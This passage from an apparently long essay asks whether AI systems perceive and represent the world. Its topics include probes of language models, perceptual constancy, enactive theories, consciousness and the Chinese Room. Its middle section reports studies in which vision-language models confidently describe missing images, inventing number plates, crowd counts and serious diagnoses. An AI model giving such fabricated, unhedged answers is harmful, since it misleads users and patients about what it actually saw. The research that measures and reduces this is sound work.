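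The two explanations could be tested with data that people did not select, such as video from a camera on a drifting buoy. If a network trained on such video grouped things as language models do, shared human data could not be the reason. Without such a test, shared human data seems the safer explanation, since it accounts for agreement on categories without assuming that the categories exist independently of people. If human perception were an interface of the kind Hoffman describes, models trained on our pictures and words would converge on that interface just as readily.

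In a positive version of this idea, Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues propose that each person builds a private model of the world from their own senses. As people talk, they settle on words that let them coordinate, and language comes to hold a collective world model that no speaker has in full. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the proposal, a language model approximates this collective model.

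This fits the evidence from maps fairly well. No single author in Llama-2's training data described how the world's towns are laid out, but thousands mentioned rivers, borders and weather. The map was worst for New York's schools and bridges, which few people write about. So far the evidence concerns a model of how things are. Decoding coordinates from Llama-2 doesn't show that language also carries a model that predicts the effects of actions.

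A collective model would also inherit its speakers' mistakes. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. A language model that places cities mainly by which words appear near their names should tend to make the same error. Researchers could test for this by checking a probe's estimates against an atlas and comparing its mistakes with people's.

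## Vision-language models that describe images they were not given

The language models discussed so far learn about the world from what people have written. A vision-language model also accepts pictures as input, so it could check what it learned from text against how things look. Several studies from 2026 found that these models often answer questions about a picture without checking it, and that many answer just as confidently when they are given no picture.

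### How a picture reaches a language model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model as an image encoder joined to a language model by a learned projection. The encoder is a network that divides the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, divided into squares 14 pixels across, produces 24 × 24 = 576 lists. The projection converts each list into the format the language model uses for tokens. These image tokens go before the user's question, and the language model processes both as one sequence.

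In training, the model is scored on how well it predicts the right answer to a question about a picture. The wording of the question may already make some answers likely, and the score is the same whether the model got the answer from the picture or from the wording. If a user asks what kind of fracture an X-ray shows but forgets to attach the image, the input has no image tokens, but a description of a fracture is still a likely continuation.

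### Confident answers about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about pictures, without the pictures, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered 20 categories, from brain scans to number plates. The researchers counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. All the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

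Many of these answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object a picture showed, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon, and described rings, a polar ice cap and dark lunar plains.

A user who asks about "this X-ray" without attaching one has already misled the model by implying that there is an image. Stronger hints that an image was present made mirages more common. A standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The same models produced fewer mirages in chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed the difference.

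Asadi and colleagues used similar wording when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often than it answered "normal". The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The models in that study date from 2025. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models, in a test that also used blank and unrelated pictures. They then used a separate, frozen image-and-text encoder to measure how well each picture matched its question. Withholding answers when the match was poor cut the rate to 7.5%.

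Training can also reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes them to ordinary training, which never scores a model's response to a blank or wrong picture. Further training that did score these responses lowered the mirage rate from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18% across ten base models. This training changed only small sets of weights added to the language model and left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been passing on enough information to reveal a blank picture, but the language model wasn't using it.

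After this training, the models no longer produced mirages when given blank pictures. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray from a different patient than the one in the question. The trained models also declined to answer questions about some valid pictures.

### How much of a test score needs the picture

A mirage can be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding with the pictures or videos removed, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The table shows results for two of the models on three of the tests, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA covers medical cases, and MMMU-Pro covers university subjects.

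| Test | Model | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures | With pictures, on questions that three models all missed without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 15% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 69% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 41% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81% | 73% |

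Without the pictures, GPT-5.1 kept about two thirds of its accuracy on these tests, and Gemini 3 Pro kept about half. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and test, accuracy without pictures was higher than the gain from adding them. But by these counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, where the pictures added slightly more.

The share of accuracy that models keep without the images also includes lucky guesses. One of the other tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that normally scores 75% could score about 50% by guessing at random, and so appear to keep two thirds of its accuracy.

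For the last column, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the picture, which was about three quarters of each test. On a test with five options per question, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so luck may explain much of the reduction.

Results on the remaining questions show that models do use pictures. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 had answered none of these questions correctly without the pictures, but it answered 67% correctly with them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, however, it scored 15% with the pictures, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The wording of those questions may suggest a wrong answer, and the pictures evidently did little to correct it.

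Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about images from the wording alone. They took a language model with 3 billion parameters that could not process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA questions it had not been trained on, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This shows that a high score on the test is possible without any ability to read an X-ray. It doesn't show that the model knew more about chests than the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 of the test's questions for patterns in the wording.

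Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without pictures. They either asked the question alone or added that the picture had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess, and on MMMU-Pro its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects.

The questions were otherwise worded identically, so GPT-5.1 had information it failed to use when guessing. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different modes. They may be right, but they tested one model with one added instruction, which also asked for reasons, and they did not look at what changed inside the model. Either way, test designers often find questions that don't need a picture by telling a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them.

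### Answering from text or from false visual content

A model could produce a mirage in at least two ways. It might answer from the text alone and add a description to suit the answer, or it might form internal states like those a real picture would cause and answer from them. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the first "textual biases" and the second "spurious images". They looked for signs of both in two models with public weights, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

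The researchers asked each question with and without its picture. If the two answers agreed and used very similar words, they labelled the answer given with the picture "mirage-like". If the model had asked for the picture when it was missing, they labelled the answer "non-mirage-like". The label is only a rough guide to whether the model used the picture, because a model that says a banana is yellow both times may still have used the picture when it had one.

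They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activity while the picture was present. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they used pairs of rephrased questions about the same picture that had received different labels. The probes were right 57–75% of the time on the main stream of activity between layers, compared with 45–67% for a classifier that had only the words of the answers. So the model's activity seems to contain some decodable information about whether an answer is mirage-like, though the probes' advantage over the classifier is small in places.

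Probes that used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture did much better, reaching 97% in one case. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels depend on how the model answered without the picture.

The case for two causes comes from differences between tests. In VQA-RAD, 98% of the questions behind mirage-like answers seemed to need the picture, according to GPT-5-mini. In MMMU-Pro it was 58%, and in MedXpertQA 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much a question's wording helps a model:

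log *p*(correct answer | the question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which with natural logarithms means the wording typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the wording typically reduced that probability by about a third. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that a model may be forming false visual content if the text doesn't help and it still answers as though it had a picture.

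But their measure concerns only the correct answer. Suppose the wording of questions like "Is there a fracture?" leads a model to answer "no" habitually. It will give the same answer with or without the X-ray, and whenever the correct answer is "yes", the wording will appear not to have helped. Answering from text could therefore explain the results on VQA-RAD too.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to future work. The test could resemble the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a language model. Researchers would look for activity that encodes, say, a shadow on the left lung in an X-ray that doesn't exist, and change it to encode one on the right lung. If the diagnosis and the rest of the description changed to match, the model would be using false visual content. If only the word "left" changed,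 the description would probably have no effect on the diagnosis. The probes found no trace of mirages in the image encoder or the projection, so any false visual content probably forms in the language model.

### What happens when expectation has no evidence to correct it

These results invite a comparison with predictive theories of human perception, in which the brain combines what it expects with what its senses report. In the standard mathematical version, each source counts in proportion to its reliability. Suppose you reach for a mug on your desk. From memory you expect it to be μ = 50 cm away, with a standard deviation of σₚ = 10 cm. This expectation is called the prior. Your eyes put the mug at *x* = 60 cm, with a standard deviation of σₛ that depends on the light. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the best estimate is

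*w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × μ, where *w* = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²).

| Light | σₛ | Weight of the senses, *w* | Best estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5 cm | 0.8 | 58 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Dim | 20 cm | 0.2 | 52 cm | 8.9 cm |
| None | Unlimited | 0 | 50 cm | 10 cm |

People often come close to this rule when they combine two senses. In a 2002 experiment, the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge they could both see and feel. As the experimenters made the visual display noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the amount expected from the reliability of each sense.

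The last row of the table, where the senses get no weight, corresponds to a missing picture. The estimate there is whatever the prior makes most likely. Mirages are similar in that the whole answer comes from expectation. Gemini 3 Pro's 200 diagnoses for each kind of image varied from run to run, as random draws from a prior would. That prior evidently does not match how common each condition is among patients, since most moles are harmless. It more likely comes from written material about medical images, which deals mostly with disease.

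The comparison fails on confidence. According to the formula, uncertainty should be greatest when there is no sensory evidence. Someone in a dark room can guess where the mug is but will not usually report seeing it, and has no grounds for a count of exactly 98 people. The models gave precise answers with no sign of doubt. Their internal probabilities might still have been spread over many answers, but the wording didn't reflect this.

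There is also little evidence that these models work by Seth's "controlled hallucination", which requires constantly predicting the input and correcting the errors. In the usual vision-language design, information passes from the image encoder to the language model but not back. These models are usually trained to predict only text, whereas a video generator has to predict images. Neither Asadi and colleagues nor Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its image tokens or responds to errors in those predictions.

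It is also unclear whether the models weigh a picture by its reliability. Researchers could test this by blurring a picture in stages. If a model follows the formula, its answers should move gradually towards those it gives with no picture, and its confidence should fall.

A closer human parallel may be Anton syndrome, a rare condition in which people who have lost their sight through brain damage deny being blind and describe surroundings they cannot see. Neurologists usually regard this as confabulation, in which a person sincerely invents an answer, rather than as hallucination. Confabulation would also better describe a model that answers from text and then adds a description, whereas hallucination would fit better if the causal test found false visual content.

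### Seeing when the picture is there

Removing pictures shows what models can do without them, but reveals little about how well they see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

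Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work and got 72%. Both are among the 18 models. The share depends partly on which questions are in the test. Pictures accompany 58% of them, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

Models tended to do better in the categories that people found harder. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and procedures (76%). On the questions kept for the final test, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

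Some of the human errors were slips by people working without a calculator or copy-and-paste. Others look more like mirages, since people also sometimes accept what a question presupposes. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. It contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, got only 65.6% right, even though only one of its three tries at each question had to be correct. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting. Yet GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 96.8% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam on a single try.

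Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered reliably, and the questions in Humanity's First Exam were chosen because older models failed on them, so neither score measures how well GPT-6 Astra sees in general. Together, the scores suggest that its failures fall mostly within a limited range of tasks, notably counting.

Human scores also depend on the test. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, showed people 960 pictures with questions, either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked. Accuracy was 67% when people glimpsed the picture before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six beat people in the second.

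You can't tell from accuracy alone whether two viewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two people each recognize 80% of a set of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, that is halfway between 68% and perfect agreement, so their error consistency, written κ, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

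In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used this measure with 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had tried to name in an earlier study. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those made errors as consistent with human errors as people's were with one another's. The other 30 still resembled people somewhat, with a typical consistency score of 78% of the human level.

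Athreya and Malladi also gave the models groups of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Seven small vision-language models did no better than always choosing the same position, though many image encoders tested on their own did better. In these small models at least, the encoder's output may contain information about how objects group that has little effect on the answer.

Kang and colleagues found a related difference between models that encode the picture before receiving the question, then choose the best-matching answer, and models that process image tokens and the question together. Errors by the first kind overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though by no more than the models' accuracy would predict. The second kind tended to share errors with people who had looked at their own pace, and this overlap exceeded what accuracy predicted.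 This is what we would expect if an encoding that must serve every question omits details relevant to only a few questions.

More reasoning helps much less with vision than with calculation. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models solved all four versions of a question on repeated tries. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If the image tokens don't distinguish overlapping keys on a ring, the model can't recover the number of keys by generating more text.

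Models can also pick up information that people miss. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT showed that networks may be responding to real patterns in these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, which many researchers had taken as evidence of a defect. They altered pictures of dogs, for instance, until a network classified them as cats, then labelled them "cat" and used them to train a new network. To a person, the training pictures looked like mislabelled dogs, but the new network recognized ordinary cats far more often than chance. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also have.

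## Whether any of these systems perceives

Of the systems discussed so far, vision-language models seem most like perceivers because they take in pictures. But the systems also differ in other ways that may matter for perception.

| System | What training rewards | What the encoding keeps | Does the system use it? | Can its model run forward? | Does current input correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
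| Simulated foragers | Payoff, from one goal or many | With one goal, good against bad squares; with many, usually low against high quantities | Yes | No | They store nothing, so each reading replaces the last |
| MuZero | Accurate rewards, values and moves | Whatever helps to predict these | Yes, in its search | Yes, but it drifts | Yes, before every move |
| Dreamer 4 | Accurate video, then also actions and rewards | The look of the last 9.6 seconds | Yes | Yes | During real play, but not during practice |
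| Video generators such as Sora | Realistic video | How scenes usually look and move | Unclear | Yes | Not once a clip has begun |
| Othello-GPT | The next move | The owner of each square | Yes | Only on moves it predicts itself | Only through later moves |
| Taxi-route networks | The next turn | The taxi's location, but not how the streets connect | No clear evidence | Yes, but detours often defeat it | Only through later directions |
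| Text-only language models | The next token | Line length, rough geography, similarity of colours | Yes for line length, partly for places, no evidence for colours | Only by producing text | Only through more text |
| Vision-language models | Text that fits a picture and a question | Broad categories well, counts and positions less well | Often, though many answers don't need the picture | No evidence for images | Partly |

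All these encodings keep what helps the system score well in training and lose much of the rest. No system does well on every criterion for perception. Othello-GPT provides some of the best evidence that a network uses what it encodes, since editing its internal board changes its moves. But its only contact with a board is through lists of moves. Vision-language models receive pictures of real scenes, yet they often describe a picture when none was provided.

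Xie and Alanwar measured how far a picture corrects what a vision-language model has read. Six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from a noisy picture and a sentence that gave a range, and on some trials the two disagreed slightly. Xie and Alanwar used each model's errors to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the picture, following the same principle as in the example of the mug in dim light. All six models relied more on the picture when it was clearer, but they adjusted too little. For every 10-point rise in the ideal weight, theirs rose by 1 to 8 points. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

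Models followed the picture more often when it contradicted a general expectation. When Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, the models reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of reporting that colour by 4 to 9 percentage points.

### Registering a stimulus and perceiving an object

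In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, the philosopher Tyler Burge separates perceiving an object from merely registering a stimulus, as a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains. A percept picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. An amoeba reacts to light, but few people would say that it sees anything. We can explain its reaction by what the light does to its surface, without mentioning accuracy.

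Perceiving is difficult because the same stimulus can have many causes. The amount of light a sheet of paper reflects to the eye is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. White paper that reflects 80% of 100 units sends 80 units to the eye, and so does nearly black paper that reflects 8% of 1,000 units. The height of an object's image in the eye depends on the object's height divided by its distance, so a 1.5-metre-high car 15 metres away and a 15-centimetre-high toy 1.5 metres away produce equally tall images.

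A creature has perceptual constancy if it represents an object's colour, size or shape as the same while the input changes. To do this for size, it must do something equivalent to multiplying the height of the object's image by the object's distance. Burge thinks constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary.

By this standard, Mark's robots only register cans. The number of cans in a square determines the label directly, so there is no variation for constancy to overcome. Othello-GPT is a less obvious case, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. But a list of moves is a record of a game, whereas Burge's constancies deal with an object's changing effects on the senses. Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes a count of 42 characters in much the same way whichever words make up the line. This also resembles constancy, but the count is a property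 of the input itself, not of something beyond it.

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 155 models more than 230 tests of constancy, mostly based on photographs and videos. The average score was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Overall scores ranged from below 20% to above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Larger models generally did better, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 13 percentage points on size constancy and 10 on shape and colour.

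Sun and colleagues ask whether the successful models compensate for changes in viewpoint and lighting or have only learned regularities from their training data. A model might classify a tilted plate as round because most plates are round. An oval plate, tilted so that its image is circular, would make a better test. Only a model with shape constancy would classify that plate as oval, since its image and the typical plate are both round.

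The evidence about robots is less direct. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. An animal that sees where a bowl is can still reach it after moving its head a little. But the network might have located the bowl correctly and then chosen the wrong movement, so the study isn't a clean test of constancy.

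Adams and Maher argue in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that constancy isn't sufficient for perception. A constancy mechanism produces one response to many different inputs. They see no reason why this would make the response accurate or inaccurate if simpler responses can't be either. A camera's automatic white balance, for example, keeps white paper looking white in both daylight and lamplight, but hardly anyone would say that the camera sees the paper.

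Burge can exclude the camera because he also thinks that sensory states have a biologically evolved function of indicating something in the environment. This requirement would also exclude every system in the table, unless simulated evolution or training can substitute for biological evolution. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that Burge's account starts with sensory systems that already have the right connections to their environment. The account explains how such systems come to perceive objects, but not how a physical system gets sensory states with those connections. Constancy is therefore better evidence of perception in an animal than in a network. In a network, it would still show that an encoding follows the object and not just the image.

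### Perceiving as something a body does

Burge places perception in automatic processes that lead from the stimulus to the percept. The psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, thought of the senses as active systems. As an animal turns its head, walks around things and handles them, it learns about its surroundings from how its sensory input changes. Enactive theories go further and hold that perceiving *is* a kind of skilled activity. The philosopher Alva Noë gives the example of a tomato, which you see as a solid object although only its front faces you. He attributes this to your practical knowledge of how its appearance would change if you moved.

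Text-only models don't perceive on either view. Their output may affect what a user types next, but they can't move around an object to find out how it looks from the other side. A vision-language model that receives one photograph has much the same limitation. A game-playing agent can turn and get a different picture. Even Mark's robots, in the version that penalized them for each direction they could see in, could turn around to look. In this respect, these simple robots come closer to perceiving than a language model trained on trillions of words, although the robots and their cans are parts of the same program.

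Robots fit these theories best. Xie and Alanwar tested a policy called OpenVLA-OFT on a simulated robot arm. In a scene that allowed ten different tasks, it carried out the instructed task 97% of the time, but only 11% when they degraded the camera image, so the image was clearly guiding the arm. In other scenes, each arrangement of objects had appeared with only one task in training. There the policy almost always carried out that task, even when the instruction named another object in view. The familiar layout seems to have triggered a familiar action, much as butyric acid makes a tick let go of its twig.

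Some enactive theories also require a system to maintain itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, describes a related group of views on which nothing can matter to a system that has nothing at stake. An animal may die if it fails to notice a predator, whereas a robot that fails to notice a bowl only gets a lower score. Present robots therefore meet the requirement for movement but not the one for self-maintenance.

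Continuous interaction with the world can't be enough for perception. Seth describes the governor of a steam engine, which has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing a valve to slow it down. The governor and the engine constantly affect each other, but the governor doesn't seem to perceive the engine's speed. An enactive theory therefore has to explain perception mainly by skill or self-maintenance.

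It is also doubtful that a perceiver has to act. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, points out that a system can learn a great deal from a video recorded by someone else, because the video shows the effects of many actions. He suggests judging a system by its internal state, which should persist while an object is out of sight, assign sights and sounds to the right sources, register uncertainty, and change when new evidence contradicts it. Dreamer 4 does poorly on persistence because its record of the world is short. Sminchisescu also warns against treating a fluent description as a perceptual state, since a model can produce such a description from what is linguistically plausible.

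### Who the interface is for

Even if perception is an interface, we can't explain it by supposing that someone inside the head looks at it, the way a user outside a computer looks at its desktop. Suppose you see a cup because an inner viewer sees a picture of it. We then have to explain how the viewer sees the picture. If it needs a picture of its own, there must be a second viewer inside the first, and so on without end. If it can see without an inner picture, we no longer have a reason to think that you need one.

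Functional accounts avoid this regress by denying that anything has to perceive the internal state. They define a percept by its causes and effects. Light from the cup produces the state, and the state guides your hand. Adams and Maher note that we see the cup, not the image that light forms on the retina. No one inside us applies the rules that lead from the light to the percept, either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Burge compares this to the solar system, which moves according to Kepler's laws without representing them.

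Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking is an example of a process without an inner viewer. Each step from the character count to the line break is simpler than the whole task and consists of arithmetic that needs no observer.

The only viewers are outside the network. They are users in the ordinary sense, such as a researcher with a probe or someone watching a Sora clip. The system's own interface contains only the information its later processing depends on, so it excludes information that only these outside viewers can use.

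If there is no inner viewer, we still need to say who or what perceives. Burge says it is the whole animal. Parts of the animal form the percept, but the percept belongs to the animal, which uses it to find food or escape danger. A robot is roughly this kind of whole, but a chatbot is a harder case. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes several things a user might be talking to, including the model, the hardware it runs on and the thread of a single conversation. A picture uploaded in one conversation normally has no effect on the others, so the thread would be a better candidate for perceiving it than the model.

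One part of a system may also register information that the system as a whole doesn't use, as Athreya and Malladi's odd-one-out test suggested for small vision-language models. If an encoder registers how objects group together but this doesn't affect the answer, it would be odd to say that the whole model perceives the grouping.

### Perceiving and experiencing

Many researchers follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel in calling a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Perceiving may not require this, so a robot might perceive a cup without experiencing anything. Burge's criterion concerns constancy and accuracy, not how anything feels. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they sincerely say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. People can also have vivid visual experiences without perceiving the room around them, as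 in dreams.

The usual case for conscious machines rests on computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* sets out a well-known argument for this view before criticizing it. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that responded to every input exactly as the originals did, you would behave as before at every stage. Replacing a single neuron surely wouldn't end your experience, and it would be strange if your experience gradually faded while you went on describing it as usual. If it wouldn't fade, then silicon can support consciousness.

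Seth repeats the philosopher Ned Block's reply that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If experience depends on biology, then it would change as the neurons disappeared, whether or not you noticed. Seth also doubts that anyone could build such parts. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. These are good reasons to think a perfect replacement is impossible in practice, but they don't show that the details a silicon part would miss affect experience. Seth accepts that they don't disprove functionalism.

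Seth himself proposes that experience depends on being alive. He thinks the brain's main job is to keep the body going by predicting and controlling things like heart rate and blood oxygen, and that emotions and moods are how we experience this control. He considers this continuous process inseparable from living material. Just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, a computer simulation of the process would not keep a body alive.

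Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, agree that the comparison with rain can't decide the matter without an account of what experience requires. They distinguish five things it might require: outward behaviour, computation, the physical causes and effects inside the system, the self-maintenance of a living organism, and an organism's interaction with its environment. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a strict functionalism on which reproducing a person's outward behaviour may not be enough for consciousness. On this view, a machine needs the right internal causal organization, but if it has that, the fact that it is made of silicon is no reason to deny that it is conscious.

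None of the systems in the table simulates a brain, so neither the replacement argument nor the rainstorm analogy applies to them directly. Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it shows only that a silicon copy of a brain would have experiences. A functionalist has to ask whether any of these networks performs the right computation, and theories of consciousness disagree about which computation that is.

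One response is to look for features that are important in several theories of consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes deriving such indicators from neuroscientific theories and using them to adjust our confidence that a system is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues list seven indicators for theories based on computation, including a world model, a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are good evidence that it has a model of the board's current state, but they provide almost no evidence about the other six indicators. For someone who thinks that experience requires a living body, the edits are irrelevant.

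Chandaria and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines such evidence with a person's confidence in each kind of theory. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions and how they read the evidence. They warn that the range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an estimate of the real probability.

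Asking the systems what they see won't help much either. Models also describe pictures that nobody has sent them, so a fluent description of a real picture is very weak evidence of visual experience.

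## Whether their internal states are about the world

A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a map of Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Anxiety with no particular object lacks it. An internal state can be right or wrong only if it is about something, so whether an AI system's states are accurate depends on whether they have intentionality.

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no computer has intentionality merely because it runs the right program. He was responding to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

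Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back based only on their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the stories. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either. In his terms, it has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (meaning).

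Some critics reply that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a reply from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block, who think there might then be two minds in one head. If so, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese would not show that the other mind doesn't understand it.

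Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

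The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's argument shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world, not that every link would fail. Fodor seems right. Searle's ignorance shows that he means nothing by the characters, but it doesn't settle whether the robot's states are about anything. Looking for someone inside the robot who knows what those states mean repeats the mistake of explaining sight by a viewer inside the head.

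### Rain, addition and banknotes

Searle also argued that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The usual counterexample is a simulated calculator, which really adds. Searle granted that his desk adding machine could calculate but denied that it had any intentionality. The philosopher Fred Dretske denied that such machines even add, arguing that we do the adding and use them as tools.

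According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers has proposed a test for whether a simulation of a thing is another example of it. The simulation passes if being that thing depends only on how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. A simulation of addition plausibly passes this test, while a simulation of rain fails it.

A system's material and organization may not settle what its internal states are about. Two robots could run the same program on the same hardware in different kitchens, and each robot's internal states might be about the kitchen its camera faces. Dretske compared this to counterfeit money. A forged banknote may match a real one in every physical detail, but it isn't money because it has the wrong history.

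If representation depends on a system's history and its connections to the world, then Searle is right that a program alone is not enough for intentionality, because the same program can run with different connections or with none. But his argument then gives no reason to think that a machine with the right connections and history would lack intentionality.

Kim makes a different criticism in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. He thinks the Chinese Room persuades us by picturing a fixed rulebook, written by someone else, whose symbols are related only by the stated rules. That was a fair picture of AI in 1980, but it doesn't fit Othello-GPT, which developed an internal representation of the board that nobody programmed. This weakens the intuition more than the argument, because Searle could in principle do the network's multiplications by hand and learn nothing about Othello. Kim accepts that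 tracking structure is not the same as grasping it, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

### Information, and the problem of error

We need a theory of content to say which connections matter. Such a theory explains what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Two examples will help compare the main theories.

The first is Mark's robot, in the version that sees squares with 2 to 8 cans as green. Green could be about the number of cans or their value. Suppose someone changes the scoring after evolution has finished, so that five cans earn nothing. The robot still sees a square with five cans as green. Is it mistaken?

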